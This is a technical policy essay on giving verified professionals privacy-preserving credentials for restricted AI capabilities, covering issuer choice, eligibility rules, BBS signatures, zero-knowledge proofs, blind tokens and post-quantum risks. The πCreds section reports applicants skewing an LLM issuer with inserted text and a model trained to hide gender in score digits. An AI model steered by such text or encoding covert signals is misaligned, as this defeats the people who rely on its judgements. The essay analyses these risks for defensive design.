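How much access a verified biologist should get is a separate decision. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) divide 542 test questions, all written by specialists with doctorates, into three sets. They recommend that models refuse the 249 most dangerous questions for everyone except researchers who test the safeguards. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get answers to another 149, on subjects such as general methods of virus engineering. Anyone should get answers to the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some are close to the boundary.

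Of the 52 models the researchers tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the two restricted sets, refusing 96.4% of the questions. It answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, with its mistakes clustered near the boundary. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, refused 5.6% of the restricted questions. The researchers did not score whether answers were correct, so the result does not show that DeepSeek-V3.1 is useful to a weapons maker. Still, open models limit what an eligibility rule can achieve in biology, as they do in security work.

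Marshall and colleagues list four obstacles to opening the middle set to verified scientists: people may share their credentials, oversight and the capacity to monitor users differ from place to place, intent is harder to verify than identity, and applicants may spoof the checks. Better technology can help with sharing and spoofing, and a careful choice of issuer can help with uneven oversight, but no issuer can certify an applicant's intent.

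In September 2026, Anthropic made public five cases involving people with real scientific occupations. The scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*), and they hid their locations and the purpose of their work (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). One reached Claude from an unsupported region through servers in the United States. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. A credential that proved only that someone was a working virologist might well have given such users access.

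### When an institution has nobody to sign

A scheme that relies on institutions also needs them to respond when their staff ask for approval. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined what happens after an AI company offers a scientist access and before the scientist gets permission to use it at work.

The study started with 15 publicly documented ways for academic researchers to access AI models or computing, captured on 19 September 2026. Ten met its criteria, and AI companies ran six of those. Two separate AI-assisted passes coded each programme's public terms on ten points, such as who could apply, how long access lasted and who was liable for its use.

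Each pass found only three hidden demands on the applicant's institution across the ten programmes, though Lavinda had expected many. Nine programmes stated who was eligible, and five accepted only certain types of institution. The terms were much vaguer about what came after approval. Six programmes did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of whether people used it. One pass found nothing about liability in five programmes, and the other found nothing in seven.

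In the two passes, eight or nine of the ten programmes were also judged not to establish a clear path from the award to the intended use without further action by the institution. This result is less certain because it includes cases that were merely unclear, and the two passes' classifications matched for only five programmes.

The second part of the study followed Lavinda's own case. An AI provider had awarded her research team a workspace with 25 seats. University policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools, so she described a plan limited to public or unrestricted data and asked what approval it needed. The system opened a ticket, but after 18 days she had received no substantive reply, and she still had none when she published. One case reported by a participant cannot show how common the problem is.

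If a credential scheme required an employer's signature, a researcher at that university would be in much the same position as a freelancer. The scheme should offer at least one route that does not require an employer's approval. It should also count how many approved people use their access, because the number of credentials issued would not reveal cases where an institution never gave permission.

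### Who should sign

Whoever checks the evidence learns the applicant's name. Choosing an issuer therefore also means choosing who will hold a list of people with access to restricted AI.

| Possible issuer | What it knows | Its incentives | What it could answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The application and the account's history | Wants customers, fears a scandal | Its own decision to grant access |
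| Employer | The person's current job and conduct | Wants its staff approved, may hide its own problems | The accuracy of its statements and its internal controls |
| Professional body | Exam results, sometimes complaints | Earns fees from candidates, needs a respected exam | The genuineness of a result |
| Government | Identity, criminal records, any licences | Wants security, may want to watch researchers | Its official records, though it may be hard to sue |
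| Independent verifier | Whatever it collects from the others | Depends on who pays | Following an agreed checking procedure |

The AI provider is the simplest choice of issuer because it already vets applicants. It could check an applicant once and issue a credential that cannot be linked to their later sessions. But the provider would still collect passports, and applicants would have to go through vetting again at the next company.

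Employers know the most about a person's daily work, and OpenAI's biology form shows that they can put their statements about it in a contract. Such statements work well for large security teams but don't help the tester in Portugal.

A professional body can certify that a candidate passed its exam, but a credential scheme should not ask it to certify that she is trustworthy. The body is much less able to judge that, because most examiners never see a candidate again unless she renews the certificate or someone complains.

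In Ghana, the government would be the natural issuer because it already accredits professionals. Governments elsewhere would have to build a register first. Some researchers would also have good reason to stay off such a register, such as those who expose flaws that their own government's agencies exploit.

The best argument for an independent verifier is that none of these bodies has all the evidence. The verifier would confirm the applicant's passport, check her certificate with the examining body, look up any CVE credits and sign a single attribute stating that she is eligible. The AI provider would not learn which certificate she holds or which flaws she found. Withholding the flaws helps protect her identity, because CVE credits are public and a particular pair of them could identify her as surely as her name.

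This arrangement has drawbacks. The AI provider can no longer assess the evidence itself, so it needs the right to audit how the verifier reaches its decisions. The verifier also becomes another place where passports are stored, unless it deletes them after checking them. A verifier paid only for approvals will tend to approve applicants. Charging the same fee for refusals removes the most direct incentive, but applicants may still favour the most lenient verifier.

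A workable rule is to make a verifier liable for failing to follow the published procedure, for instance by never contacting the examining body. If it had to pay for every crime a credential holder later committed, it would probably approve only the employees of large firms, while with no liability at all it could skip the checks.

### An eligibility rule for the penetration tester

The verifier needs a rule that two different reviewers would apply in the same way. For a tier that unlocks penetration testing, it could be

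$$\text{eligible} = I \land (C \lor V) \land \lnot R$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". The terms are as follows:

- $I$ (identity): the verifier has proofed the applicant's identity and found no other live credential in her name.
- $C$ (certification): she has passed a supervised, practical exam in attack work within the last three years, and the examining body has confirmed it.
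- $V$ (vulnerabilities): public records credit her with at least two flaws published in the last 24 months, in software from two different maintainers, neither of them herself or her employer.
- $R$ (revocation): the verifier has withdrawn her credential.

These numbers are judgement calls. The three-year period matches the life of an OSCP+ certificate. The 24-month period leaves time for flaws that stay confidential until a fix is ready, and requiring two maintainers makes it harder for one friend to supply both credits. Before adopting the rule, a scheme should test it on a group of known professionals to see whom it wrongly rejects. The credential would last at most a year, and would expire earlier if the evidence behind it does.

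The tester in Portugal satisfies $I$ with her Brazilian passport. The exam she took last year satisfies $C$, so she doesn't need to have published any flaws. She also doesn't need a company or a second certified colleague. A self-taught bug hunter with no certificate can qualify through $V$, and so can a university researcher whose IT department never replies. To work on a client's systems, each of them would still need the client's permission for that job.

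An incident responder who has never taken an attack exam or published a vulnerability would fail. That is reasonable for a tier that unlocks exploit writing but not for a defensive tier, where confirmation from an employer or a FIRST member team could replace $C$ and $V$.

Only $R$ would have helped against Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, the security professionals who carried out ransomware attacks, and only after someone had connected them to the attacks.

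## Proving a qualification without revealing identity

Suppose an independent issuer has checked the Brazilian penetration tester's passport and exam result and found her eligible. She now needs to prove this to a US provider without revealing who she is. Leaving her name out of the credential helps, but isn't enough to make her anonymous.

### Why a signed certificate works as a tracking number

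The simplest credential is a sentence with the issuer's digital signature attached. The sentence might be "The holder of this key may use penetration-testing capabilities until 30 November 2027", followed by the tester's public key.

The signature is a number more than a hundred digits long, and no other certificate has the same one. If the tester presents the certificate on Monday and Friday, the provider sees the same number both times. Two providers can match her sessions by comparing the numbers they have received. The issuer made the signature, so it can keep a copy beside her name, and anyone who obtains that record can use the number to identify her. Her public key can be used to link her sessions and identify her in the same way.

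The issuer could instead give every eligible person an identical certificate with no key in it. Nobody could then tell the holders apart, but a single leaked copy would work for anyone who downloaded it. So each holder needs her own credential and a way to use it without showing the part that makes it unique.

Designers can choose from four main methods. The table covers only the credential, but a payment or IP address can still identify the user.

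| Method | What the provider learns | What issuer and provider learn by pooling records | What the issuer must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted hashes | The attributes shown, and whether it has seen this copy before | Who the holder is | Hash each attribute separately and issue many copies |
| BBS signatures | The attributes shown | Nothing more, if many holders share those attributes | Adopt a new signature algorithm |
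| Zero-knowledge proofs over existing documents | That a stated condition holds and, normally, who issued the document | Nothing more, if many holders meet the condition | Nothing |
| Blindly signed tokens | That the token is genuine | Nothing more, if many people collect tokens under the same key | Run a token service with a key for each tier |

### Hiding attributes with salted hashes

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Anyone with the text can compute its fingerprint, but the only way to recover the text from the fingerprint is to guess. SD-JWT, a format for web credentials, and the international standard for driving licences on phones both use hashes for selective disclosure.

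The issuer hashes each attribute together with its own random number, called a salt, and signs a list of the hashes. The tester receives the signed list along with the attributes and salts. To show that she is eligible, she sends the provider the list, the attribute "eligible" and that attribute's salt. The provider hashes the attribute and salt together and checks that the result is on the list. It sees her nationality and the name of her exam only as hashes.

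The salts prevent guessing. There are only about 200 nationalities, so without a salt the provider could hash each one until it found a match.

This method hides attributes well, but the tester has to present the same signed list every time, so the list can be used to track her as easily as a plain certificate. The usual remedy is to issue many copies, each with new salts, a new key and a new signature, and to use each copy once. A tester who runs four sessions a day for 250 working days would need 1,000 copies a year. Single-use copies stop the provider from linking her sessions, but the issuer can record which copies it gave her. If the provider and issuer pool their records, they can identify her in every session.

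Another weakness of selective disclosure is that the holder can only show or hide a whole attribute. ISRG, the non-profit whose Let's Encrypt service issues security certificates to websites, gives an example in *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*. If a website admits only residents of one country, a visitor whose document has only an address field must reveal the full address, which identifies a household. The issuer can avoid this by adding a separate "country" attribute, but only if it foresees the need.

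In return, the issuer keeps its existing signature algorithm, and the software is simple. Salted hashes suit a scheme in which users trust the issuer not to share its records. They are a poor fit for the tester if she worries that an intelligence service could demand records from both sides.

### How BBS hides the signature

BBS signatures let a holder prove that she has a valid signature without showing it. They are named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who published the original scheme in 2004. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) specifies a version for use on the internet. In mid-2026 it was still a draft, at revision 10, and the IRTF, the internet research body responsible for it, had not yet published it as a finished specification.

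BBS works with points on elliptic curves, which a computer can add together or multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer work back from the result to the whole number in a reasonable time. Recovering that number is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the issuer's key stays secret only if the problem is hard.

To make its key, the issuer picks a secret number $x$ and publishes the point $W = x \cdot P_2$, where $P_2$ is a standard point that everyone uses.

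**Signing.** The issuer encodes each attribute as a number $m_i$. The tester's might be her eligibility, an expiry date, her nationality and the name of her exam. Each position in the credential has its own public point $H_i$, and the issuer combines everything into one point:

$$B = P_1 + \sum_i m_i \cdot H_i$$

It then picks a random number $e$ and computes

$$A = \frac{1}{x+e} \cdot B$$

The signature is the pair $(A, e)$. Only someone who knows $x$ can do this division. The signature is the same size however many attributes it covers.

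**Checking.** The check uses a pairing, a function written $e(\cdot,\cdot)$ that takes two points and returns a value. (The $e$ standing alone is still the random number.) Multipliers can move freely between the two inputs of a pairing, so $e(a \cdot P, Q) = e(P, a \cdot Q)$. The multiplier $x+e$ in the second input therefore cancels the division in the first:

$$e(A,\; W + e \cdot P_2) = e\!\left(\tfrac{1}{x+e} \cdot B,\; (x+e) \cdot P_2\right) = e(B, P_2)$$

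The tester runs this check when she receives the credential. Sending $A$ and $e$ to the provider unchanged would again give it a number for tracking her, so she disguises them first.

**Re-randomising.** For each session the tester picks a new random number $r$ and computes

$$A' = r \cdot A, \qquad B' = r \cdot B - e \cdot A'$$

Since $(x+e) \cdot A = B$, it follows that $B' = x \cdot A'$. The provider can confirm this without knowing $x$, by checking that $e(A', W) = e(B', P_2)$. The full draft uses a second random number and an extra term in $B$, but the principle is the same.

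Ordinary numbers can stand in for the points to show the pattern. Let $x = 7$, $e = 3$ and $B = 50$, so $A = 50/10 = 5$. On Monday the tester picks $r = 4$ and sends $A' = 20$ and $B' = 200 - 60 = 140$. On Friday she picks $r = 9$ and sends $A' = 45$ and $B' = 450 - 135 = 315$. In both pairs the second number is seven times the first, as it would be for any credential from this issuer. The provider learns that the issuer signed something, but has no number that it can match between the two days. (With ordinary numbers it could divide and discover the secret 7. With curve points it can't.)

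**Proving the attributes.** The pair $(A', B')$ isn't enough by itself, because someone who had seen one valid pair could multiply both halves by the same number and make another. The tester also has to prove that $B'$ comes from a credential with the attributes she is showing. Writing out $B$ gives

$$B' = r \cdot \Big(P_1 + \sum_{\text{shown}} m_i \cdot H_i\Big) + \sum_{\text{hidden}} (r m_j) \cdot H_j - e \cdot A'$$

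The provider can compute the bracketed part itself. The tester proves that she knows numbers $r$, $r m_j$ and $e$ that make the equation true, without revealing any of them.

For example, suppose she wants to prove that she knows a single number $k$, where $K = k \cdot G$ and everyone knows $K$ and $G$. She picks a random $t$ and computes $T = t \cdot G$. She hashes $T$ together with the rest of the presentation and a fresh number from the provider to get a challenge $c$. The fresh number stops an eavesdropper from reusing an old proof. Her answer is $s = t + ck$, and the provider checks that $s \cdot G = T + c \cdot K$. The random $t$ masks $k$, so the answer reveals nothing about it. Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same $T$ could work out $k$ from the difference between the answers, so somebody who doesn't know $k$ can prepare for at most one challenge. The BBS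 proof does the same with several numbers at once.

The issuer has kept $A$ and $e$, but pooling records with the provider doesn't help it identify the tester, because every credential it has signed could have produced the same $A'$ with some choice of $r$. The tester's anonymity set is everyone whose credential contains the attributes she showed. A dishonest issuer could shrink that set by giving her a unique expiry date or signing her credential with a key used for nobody else. The scheme should therefore round expiry dates to the end of a month, and the issuer should publish one public key per tier where holders' software can check it.

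Some providers will want to recognise returning users. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) describes an extension that lets a single provider do this.

If a programmer leaves one of the values out of the hash that produces $c$, a cheat may be able to choose that value afterwards and forge a proof. In *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi warn that researchers have found subtle flaws even in well-audited systems, and that some published protocols lack the security properties their designers describe. The three, who work at Brave, the maker of a privacy-focused browser, still regard zero-knowledge proofs as an essential tool.

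Such flaws are more serious here than in an ordinary certificate system, where the issuer can check a suspicious certificate against its records, because a forged anonymous proof looks like every other proof. The BBS draft includes worked examples with known answers, which catch software that rejects valid proofs but are less likely to catch software that accepts invalid ones. A provider should therefore commission tests with malformed proofs before it unlocks anything dangerous.

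### Proving the eligibility rule

To qualify for the penetration-testing tier, a tester needs a checked identity ($I$), either a recent attack exam ($C$) or published vulnerabilities ($V$), and a credential that the issuer has not withdrawn. The easiest way to prove the first two conditions is for the issuer to check them and sign a single attribute, "eligible", which the tester shows while hiding her other attributes. Checking for withdrawal requires a separate mechanism because it needs up-to-date information from the issuer.

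A single attribute works less well if providers want different rules, for example if one accepts either kind of evidence and another requires the exam. The issuer could then sign $I$, $C$ and $V$ separately, but the tester would want to prove "$C$ or $V$" without revealing which applies to her. Core BBS can't do this because it can only reveal or hide each attribute.

Kalos, one of the draft's authors, describes an add-on called committed disclosure. The holder puts a hidden attribute in a sealed mathematical envelope, called a commitment, and proves that its contents match the signed credential. She can then prove further statements about the contents. If $C$ is 1 for someone who passed the exam and 0 for someone who didn't, its commitment is

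$$K_C = C \cdot G + s_C \cdot H$$

where $s_C$ is a random number that hides $C$. If $C = 1$, then $K_C - G = s_C \cdot H$. The tester can therefore prove that $C = 1$ by proving that she knows $s_C$, using the method above. The commitment $K_V$ works the same way for published vulnerabilities.

To prove that at least one of them is 1, she gives two such proofs and splits the provider's challenge $c$ between them however she likes, as long as $c_1 + c_2 = c$. If she has passed the exam but published nothing, she picks $c_2$ and its answer before seeing $c$, then works backwards to a starting value that makes the false proof look valid. Once the provider sends $c$, $c_1$ must be $c - c_2$, and she can answer it only because she passed the exam. The provider sees two valid proofs and cannot tell which one she faked.

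A rule such as "within the last three years" needs another add-on, a range proof, which shows that a hidden date falls after a cut-off. Repeated range proofs can reveal more than each does alone. In an example from Celi and colleagues, a user proves that she is between 20 and 22 and two months later that she is over 21, which narrows down her date of birth. A provider that recognised a tester between sessions could narrow down the exam date in the same way by changing its cut-off.

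The single attribute is better for a first version because it needs the least code and every eligible person presents the same thing. Separate attributes are worth adding once two providers disagree about the rule.

The mathematics cannot correct false information. If the issuer accepted a forged passport or a vulnerability report that a friend had planted, the resulting proof is still valid, and the provider never sees the evidence that might expose the mistake.

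*zk-creds* (Rosenberg, White and colleagues, 2023) addresses a related danger, that a thief could steal the issuer's signing key and create credentials nobody knows about. The issuer adds a commitment for each credential to a public list instead of signing the credential. The holder then proves that her credential is on the list without showing which entry is hers. Anyone can count the entries and notice an unexplained jump, and the issuer can remove bad entries. Each entry can also come with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches a real document. A public list would help auditors of a scheme for security researchers, but it could not expose an applicant who passed the issuer's checks with false evidence.

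### Using documents that people already have

BBS requires issuers to adopt an algorithm that most don't use. ISRG points out that the algorithms best suited to zero-knowledge proofs lack approval from government bodies such as NIST, and that even with that approval, replacing every passport and driving licence would take years.

The alternative is to use an existing document unchanged and generate the proof entirely on the holder's device. A passport chip or a digital driving licence already contains signed data. The holder's software uses this data to prove a statement such as "I have a document with a valid signature from this authority, and the document shows that I am over 18". The provider receives the proof but never sees the document or its signature.

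To make such a proof, the software translates the entire check into a long list of simple equations, called a circuit, and proves that it has values satisfying all of them. The standard algorithms are awkward to translate. For example, a typical mobile driving licence is about two kilobytes long, and hashing it with the common algorithm SHA-256 requires repeating a complicated calculation on 30 successive blocks.

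In 2023, zk-creds showed that this could be practical. Rosenberg and colleagues turned unmodified US passports into anonymous credentials without involving the passport authority. After an initial setup, a user could prove her age to a video site in under 150 milliseconds. The system used proofs that need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates the public parameters from secret numbers and then has to destroy those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

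Longfellow, developed at Google, avoids the trusted setup and is optimised for the signatures in existing identity documents. Its designers reported in 2024 that a phone needed about 1.2 seconds to produce a proof from a mobile identity document. ISRG has been writing its own implementation, which the SIROS Foundation plans to add to a wallet for the European Union's digital identity system. Crescent, from UC Berkeley and Microsoft Research, does a slower calculation once for each credential. Its designers say each proof after that takes tens of milliseconds.

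Microsoft's *Vega* is newer and also needs no trusted setup. Vega takes 92 milliseconds to prove someone's age from a mobile driving licence, and the provider takes 23 milliseconds to check the 108-kilobyte proof. A smaller credential takes 62 milliseconds and gives an 83-kilobyte proof. Microsoft describes the hardware only as a "commodity client device", so an old phone might be noticeably slower. A BBS proof that hides ten attributes is much smaller, at roughly 600 bytes, but at these speeds neither method would noticeably delay a sign-in.

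Vega gets much of its speed by treating the 30 hashing steps as copies of one small problem. It combines, or folds, the copies into a single problem and proves that once. Some of the work depends only on the document, so the phone does it once and stores the result. Before each use, the phone mixes new random numbers into the stored values so that the provider cannot link two proofs.

The phone also uses a key held in its secure chip to sign a fresh number from the provider. Vega proves inside the circuit that this key matches the one in the document, so the provider never sees the key and can't use it for tracking.

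Vega also avoids fully parsing the document in the circuit, because working out where each field begins and ends would make the circuit large. Instead, Vega's software supplies a starting byte position for a field, and the circuit checks that the right label appears there and that the bytes are contiguous. Microsoft argues that this is safe because a trusted issuer signed the document, so it must be well formed.

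Celi and colleagues describe parsing mismatches as a neglected weakness of zero-knowledge systems. An attacker may be able to craft a document that the proof software reads differently from other software, for instance by hiding one field inside another. They do not show that Vega has this flaw, but its shortcut depends on the issuer controlling what goes into the document. A passport office controls its document format tightly, but a certification body that lets candidates type in their own display name might sign a name containing bytes that look like another field's label. Such an issuer should restrict what candidates can enter.

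The tester's larger obstacle is that her passport covers only part of the identity check. To prove her qualification, she needs a digitally signed document from the examining body in a format that the proof software can read, so an unsigned PDF won't work. Microsoft lists proving professional status among Vega's uses, such as showing that someone is a licensed physician, but that example also assumes that somebody has digitally signed the licence.

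### Tokens signed blind

The fourth method uses no attributes. The issuer signs a random number without seeing it, and the signed number becomes a one-time ticket. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed this technique, called a blind signature, in the early 1980s. He compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a slip inside that the signer never sees.

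One version uses RSA, an older signature method that works with remainders after division by a large number $N$. The issuer has a public exponent $k$ and a private exponent $d$, chosen so that raising a number to one power and then the other gives the original number back. The tester's software picks a random token, hashes it to a number $h$ and picks a random blinding number $b$. It sends the issuer $h \cdot b^k$. The issuer confirms that she is eligible, raises what it received to the power $d$ and returns

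$$(h \cdot b^k)^d = h^d \cdot b$$

She divides by $b$ and has $h^d$, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen.

As a small example, let $N = 33$, $k = 3$, $d = 7$, $h = 4$ and $b = 2$. The tester sends $4 \cdot 2^3 = 32$. The issuer computes $32^7$, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33, and sends back that remainder. She divides it by 2 to get 16. When she presents the token, the provider computes $16^3 = 4096$, finds that the remainder is 4 and accepts the token. The issuer has seen only 32, and the provider has seen only 4 and 16. For any token, some value of $b$ would connect it to the issuer's number, so the issuer and provider can't tell which token was hers by comparing records.

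Timing could still link a token to her. If she is the only person to collect tokens on a Sunday night and one reaches the provider a minute later, it is obviously hers. Her software should therefore collect tokens in batches well before she needs them. As with BBS, the issuer also has to use the same public key for everyone in a tier, because a key reserved for her would identify all her tokens as hers.

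A token is a number, so using it twice would link the two sessions. The provider therefore accepts each token only once and keeps a list of used tokens. A token proves only that the person who collected it was eligible at the time, and that person could give it to someone else.

Rosenberg and colleagues name Privacy Pass, a system of such tokens, among the few anonymous schemes that people have used in practice, though they don't count it as a full anonymous credential. Tokens would work well for a provider that has only a few tiers and needs no other facts about the user. If the provider also needs the user's country, for example to follow an export rule, it would need a separate key for each combination of tier and country, and the anonymity sets would soon become small.

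### Certifying facts that no issuer has signed

Many penetration testers have good evidence of their skill that nobody will sign, such as client reports or a private bug bounty history. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model read such records in private and certify a conclusion about them.

The process runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep even the computer's operator from seeing or changing what happens there. The user gives it access to her account on an approved website. Software inside the environment fetches the records over a normal encrypted connection, so the website's operator doesn't need to cooperate or even know about the scheme. The model reads the records under a fixed, public prompt and gives its conclusion. The environment signs the conclusion together with an attestation,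 which is evidence of exactly what code ran. The prototype works with financial, health, email and code records.

For the tester, the prompt might be "Do these two years of private reports show regular experience of attack work?" This would help people the eligibility rule now excludes because their findings are confidential. But the tester might first need her clients' permission, since she would be sending details of their vulnerabilities to a machine in someone else's data centre.

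A πCred also isn't anonymous as issued. It contains the holder's public key and a unique signature, so it has the same tracking problem as a plain certificate. Breckenridge and colleagues designed it only for issuance and suggest combining it with a system such as zk-creds for presentation.

The security argument assumes that the protected hardware works, that no attacker has physical access to it and that the websites don't help users cheat. The first two assumptions are substantial, because other researchers have tampered with a machine's memory connections to extract the keys that sign attestations, and anyone with such a key can forge a credential. The prototype runs on Google's cloud and relies on Google to sign the attestation, so users and providers have to trust Google as well as the chip makers.

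The model can also make mistakes, and an applicant can try to cause them. Breckenridge and colleagues tested this with a credential that scored how well someone knew electronics, from 0 to 10, based on real Amazon purchase histories. They treated the scores of three frontier models as correct. The small open model that issued the credential differed from the nearest of those scores by 0.45 points on average. An attacker who could add only real purchases raised the average error to 1.24 points with $20 and 1.75 with $100. An attacker who could insert arbitrary text caused a far larger error at no cost.

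The attack was simple, so a determined applicant could probably do better, though a stronger model might also be harder to fool. The result matters most for choosing which records to accept. An applicant has to spend money to add purchases to her record, but she can email herself a description of an imaginary penetration test for free. A scheme should therefore accept only records that other people control, such as a platform's log of paid bounties.

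A provider that supplies the model could also cheat, by training it to hide a private fact in an innocent-looking answer. In the researchers' test, a model scored people from 0 to 100 and used the last digit to signal whether they were male or female. An observer could recover the person's gender 97 to 100% of the time, but only 55 to 65% of the time when scores had to stay within five points of the honest answer. Guessing would give 50%. A plain "eligible" or "not eligible" leaves little room for such signals. A πCred for restricted access should not include a written explanation, which leaves much more.

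At present, πCreds are better suited to supplementing an issuer's checks than replacing them. An issuer could accept one as evidence of experience and still do its own identity check.

### Quantum computers and the warning of December 2026

BBS and most current identity documents depend on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one yet, but such a computer would create two separate problems for a credential scheme, each requiring different precautions.

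The first is forgery. An attacker could compute the issuer's secret $x$ from the public point $W$ and sign credentials for anyone. The damage would begin when the attack became possible and end when providers stopped accepting the old key, so it would not affect who used a model in 2026.

Loss of past anonymity would be harder to repair, because a provider could store today's proofs and try to identify the users decades later. BBS proofs resist this and, according to Looker and colleagues, keep their hiding properties even against an attacker with a quantum computer. Because $r$ is random, every credential with the same shown attributes could have produced the recorded $A'$, and more computing power doesn't reveal which one did. Blind RSA tokens have the same protection, because for every token there is a blinding number that fits.

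The encryption around the proof may be less durable. When the tester applied, she sent the issuer her passport over the internet. An eavesdropper who recorded that connection could read the passport if the encryption were later broken (a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack). Her prompts, and any encrypted copy of her identity that the scheme keeps for investigators, are exposed to the same risk.

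This concern became more pressing in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that quantum computers are not expected to break. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement does not name the algorithms. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, to which both plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027.

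Cryptographers tried to work out from the NSA's advice what the companies had found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noted that the agency had told operators to look for systems using most of the common elliptic curves, and concluded that the widely used 256-bit curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The NSA's list also included pairing-based cryptography, the family that includes BBS. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), also infers that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough, but that RSA still seems acceptable.

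Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA already preferred RSA and a larger curve in its earlier guidance, so it would have repeated those preferences in the new advice whether or not anyone had found an attack. But on 8 December, Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, relayed a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic curve cryptography. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company has confirmed it.

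If it is correct, attackers may be able to forge some credentials without a quantum computer. This would cast doubt on BBS and on documents and phone keys that use P-256. Bormann (2026) proposes a format that can tie a BBS credential to a P-256 key on the holder's device, and such a credential would rely on both. Longfellow's proofs rest on hash functions rather than elliptic curves, but that doesn't help if an attacker can forge the P-256 signature on the underlying document. Blind RSA tokens would not have this weakness, but a quantum computer could still break them.

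Salted-hash credentials are the easiest to protect against quantum attacks, because the issuer can sign the same list of hashes with ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, and send every holder new copies. No comparable standard exists for BBS, so the most private methods are also the hardest to replace. Newer algorithms carry their own risks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that a model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system uses.

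A scheme that starts now can still use BBS or blind tokens if the issuer keeps credentials short-lived and has a tested ML-DSA version with salted hashes ready as a replacement. If BBS failed, the tester would keep her access, but until a private replacement arrived, the issuer and the provider could identify her by pooling their records. The connection she uses to send her passport needs post-quantum encryption from the first day, because an eavesdropper could record the traffic and decrypt it later.

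## Stopping credentials from being lent, stolen or used after withdrawal

Anyone who has a credential's secret key can use the credential, and anonymity makes it harder to notice when someone other than the owner does. Suppose the Brazilian penetration tester copies her credential and key to nine friends. If she had an ordinary account, the provider would see it in use in ten cities at once and could suspend it. With unlinkable proofs, the provider sees ten sessions by approved users, just as it would if ten honest testers had signed in.

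Theft looks the same to the provider, and the tester may not notice it. Withdrawal is also harder, because the usual method is to put a credential's serial number on a blocklist, and an anonymous credential never shows one.

*LinkDID* (2023), a proposal for a digital identity system, describes anonymity and non-transferability as "fundamentally in conflict" for this reason. Its holders must prove in zero knowledge that they know the private key behind an identifier in a public registry, and that the credential belongs to that identifier. This stops someone who has copied only the credential, but the tester can still lend hers to friends by giving them the private key as well. The key is safer in a device that won't release it even to its owner.

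### Keys that stay in the hardware

Security keys, which are small devices that plug into a computer, and the secure chips in most phones can create a secret key and use it without revealing it. A passkey is a login that can work this way. The website sends a fresh number, and the device signs it with a key it uses only for that website's address, so a thief who lures the tester to a fake login page gets nothing that works on the real one.

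OpenAI introduced its passkey rule in stages. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* quotes the company as requiring stronger account protection from 1 June 2026 for individuals who used its most permissive cyber models. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-on system resists phishing. Biometric Update reports that since 1 September every individual member of the trusted access programme has had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey. Members who don't can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access to its models. The hardware requirement matters because some passkeys exist only in software that can copy them from one device to another.

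Anthropic's rules also cover programs, which usually sign in with an API key, a long password sent with every request. Anyone who finds the key in a configuration file can use it from anywhere. Anthropic has required organisations with Defense Access to replace these keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the Defense Access tier no longer allows long-lived keys and requires a login that resists phishing. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers already require API keys to be turned off.

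Anthropic recommends switching to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to a system its owner already runs and exchanges that proof for a short-lived pass. This suits a company with its own cloud systems, but a freelancer who runs a script on her laptop may have no identity system to use.

The two companies apply these rules to accounts whose owners they have identified, but a passkey could protect an unnamed account just as well. The device makes a different key for each website, so the passkey acts as a separate pseudonym at each provider. Each provider can recognise the tester when she returns, but two providers can't match her keys. If she also wants her sessions at a single provider to be unlinkable, her device has to sign the fresh number and then prove in zero knowledge that it did, as Microsoft's Vega does.

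*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) points out that binding a credential to a device doesn't stop its owner from lending the device. The tester could also leave her security key plugged in and let friends control her computer remotely. Most security keys sign only after a touch, so she would have to be there for each new session, but she might be willing to do that if she were paid.

Hardware also makes accidents worse. If the key can't leave the device, a tester who loses or breaks her phone loses her credential too. One remedy is to split the key among three devices so that any two can sign together. The issuer can also cancel the old credential and issue a new one, but this requires a reliable way to cancel credentials.

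### Making lending risky

A designer can also give holders a reason not to lend their credentials. One old idea is to use the same secret for all of a person's credentials, so that lending one means lending them all. The tester might share her access to an AI model, but probably not if that also let her friends open bank accounts in her name.

According to *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), Hyperledger AnonCreds, an anonymous credential system already in large-scale use, doesn't deter lending in practice. Issuers see a holder's secret only in blinded form, so she can use a new, worthless secret for the credential she plans to lend unless the issuer makes her prove that it matches the secret in an earlier credential.

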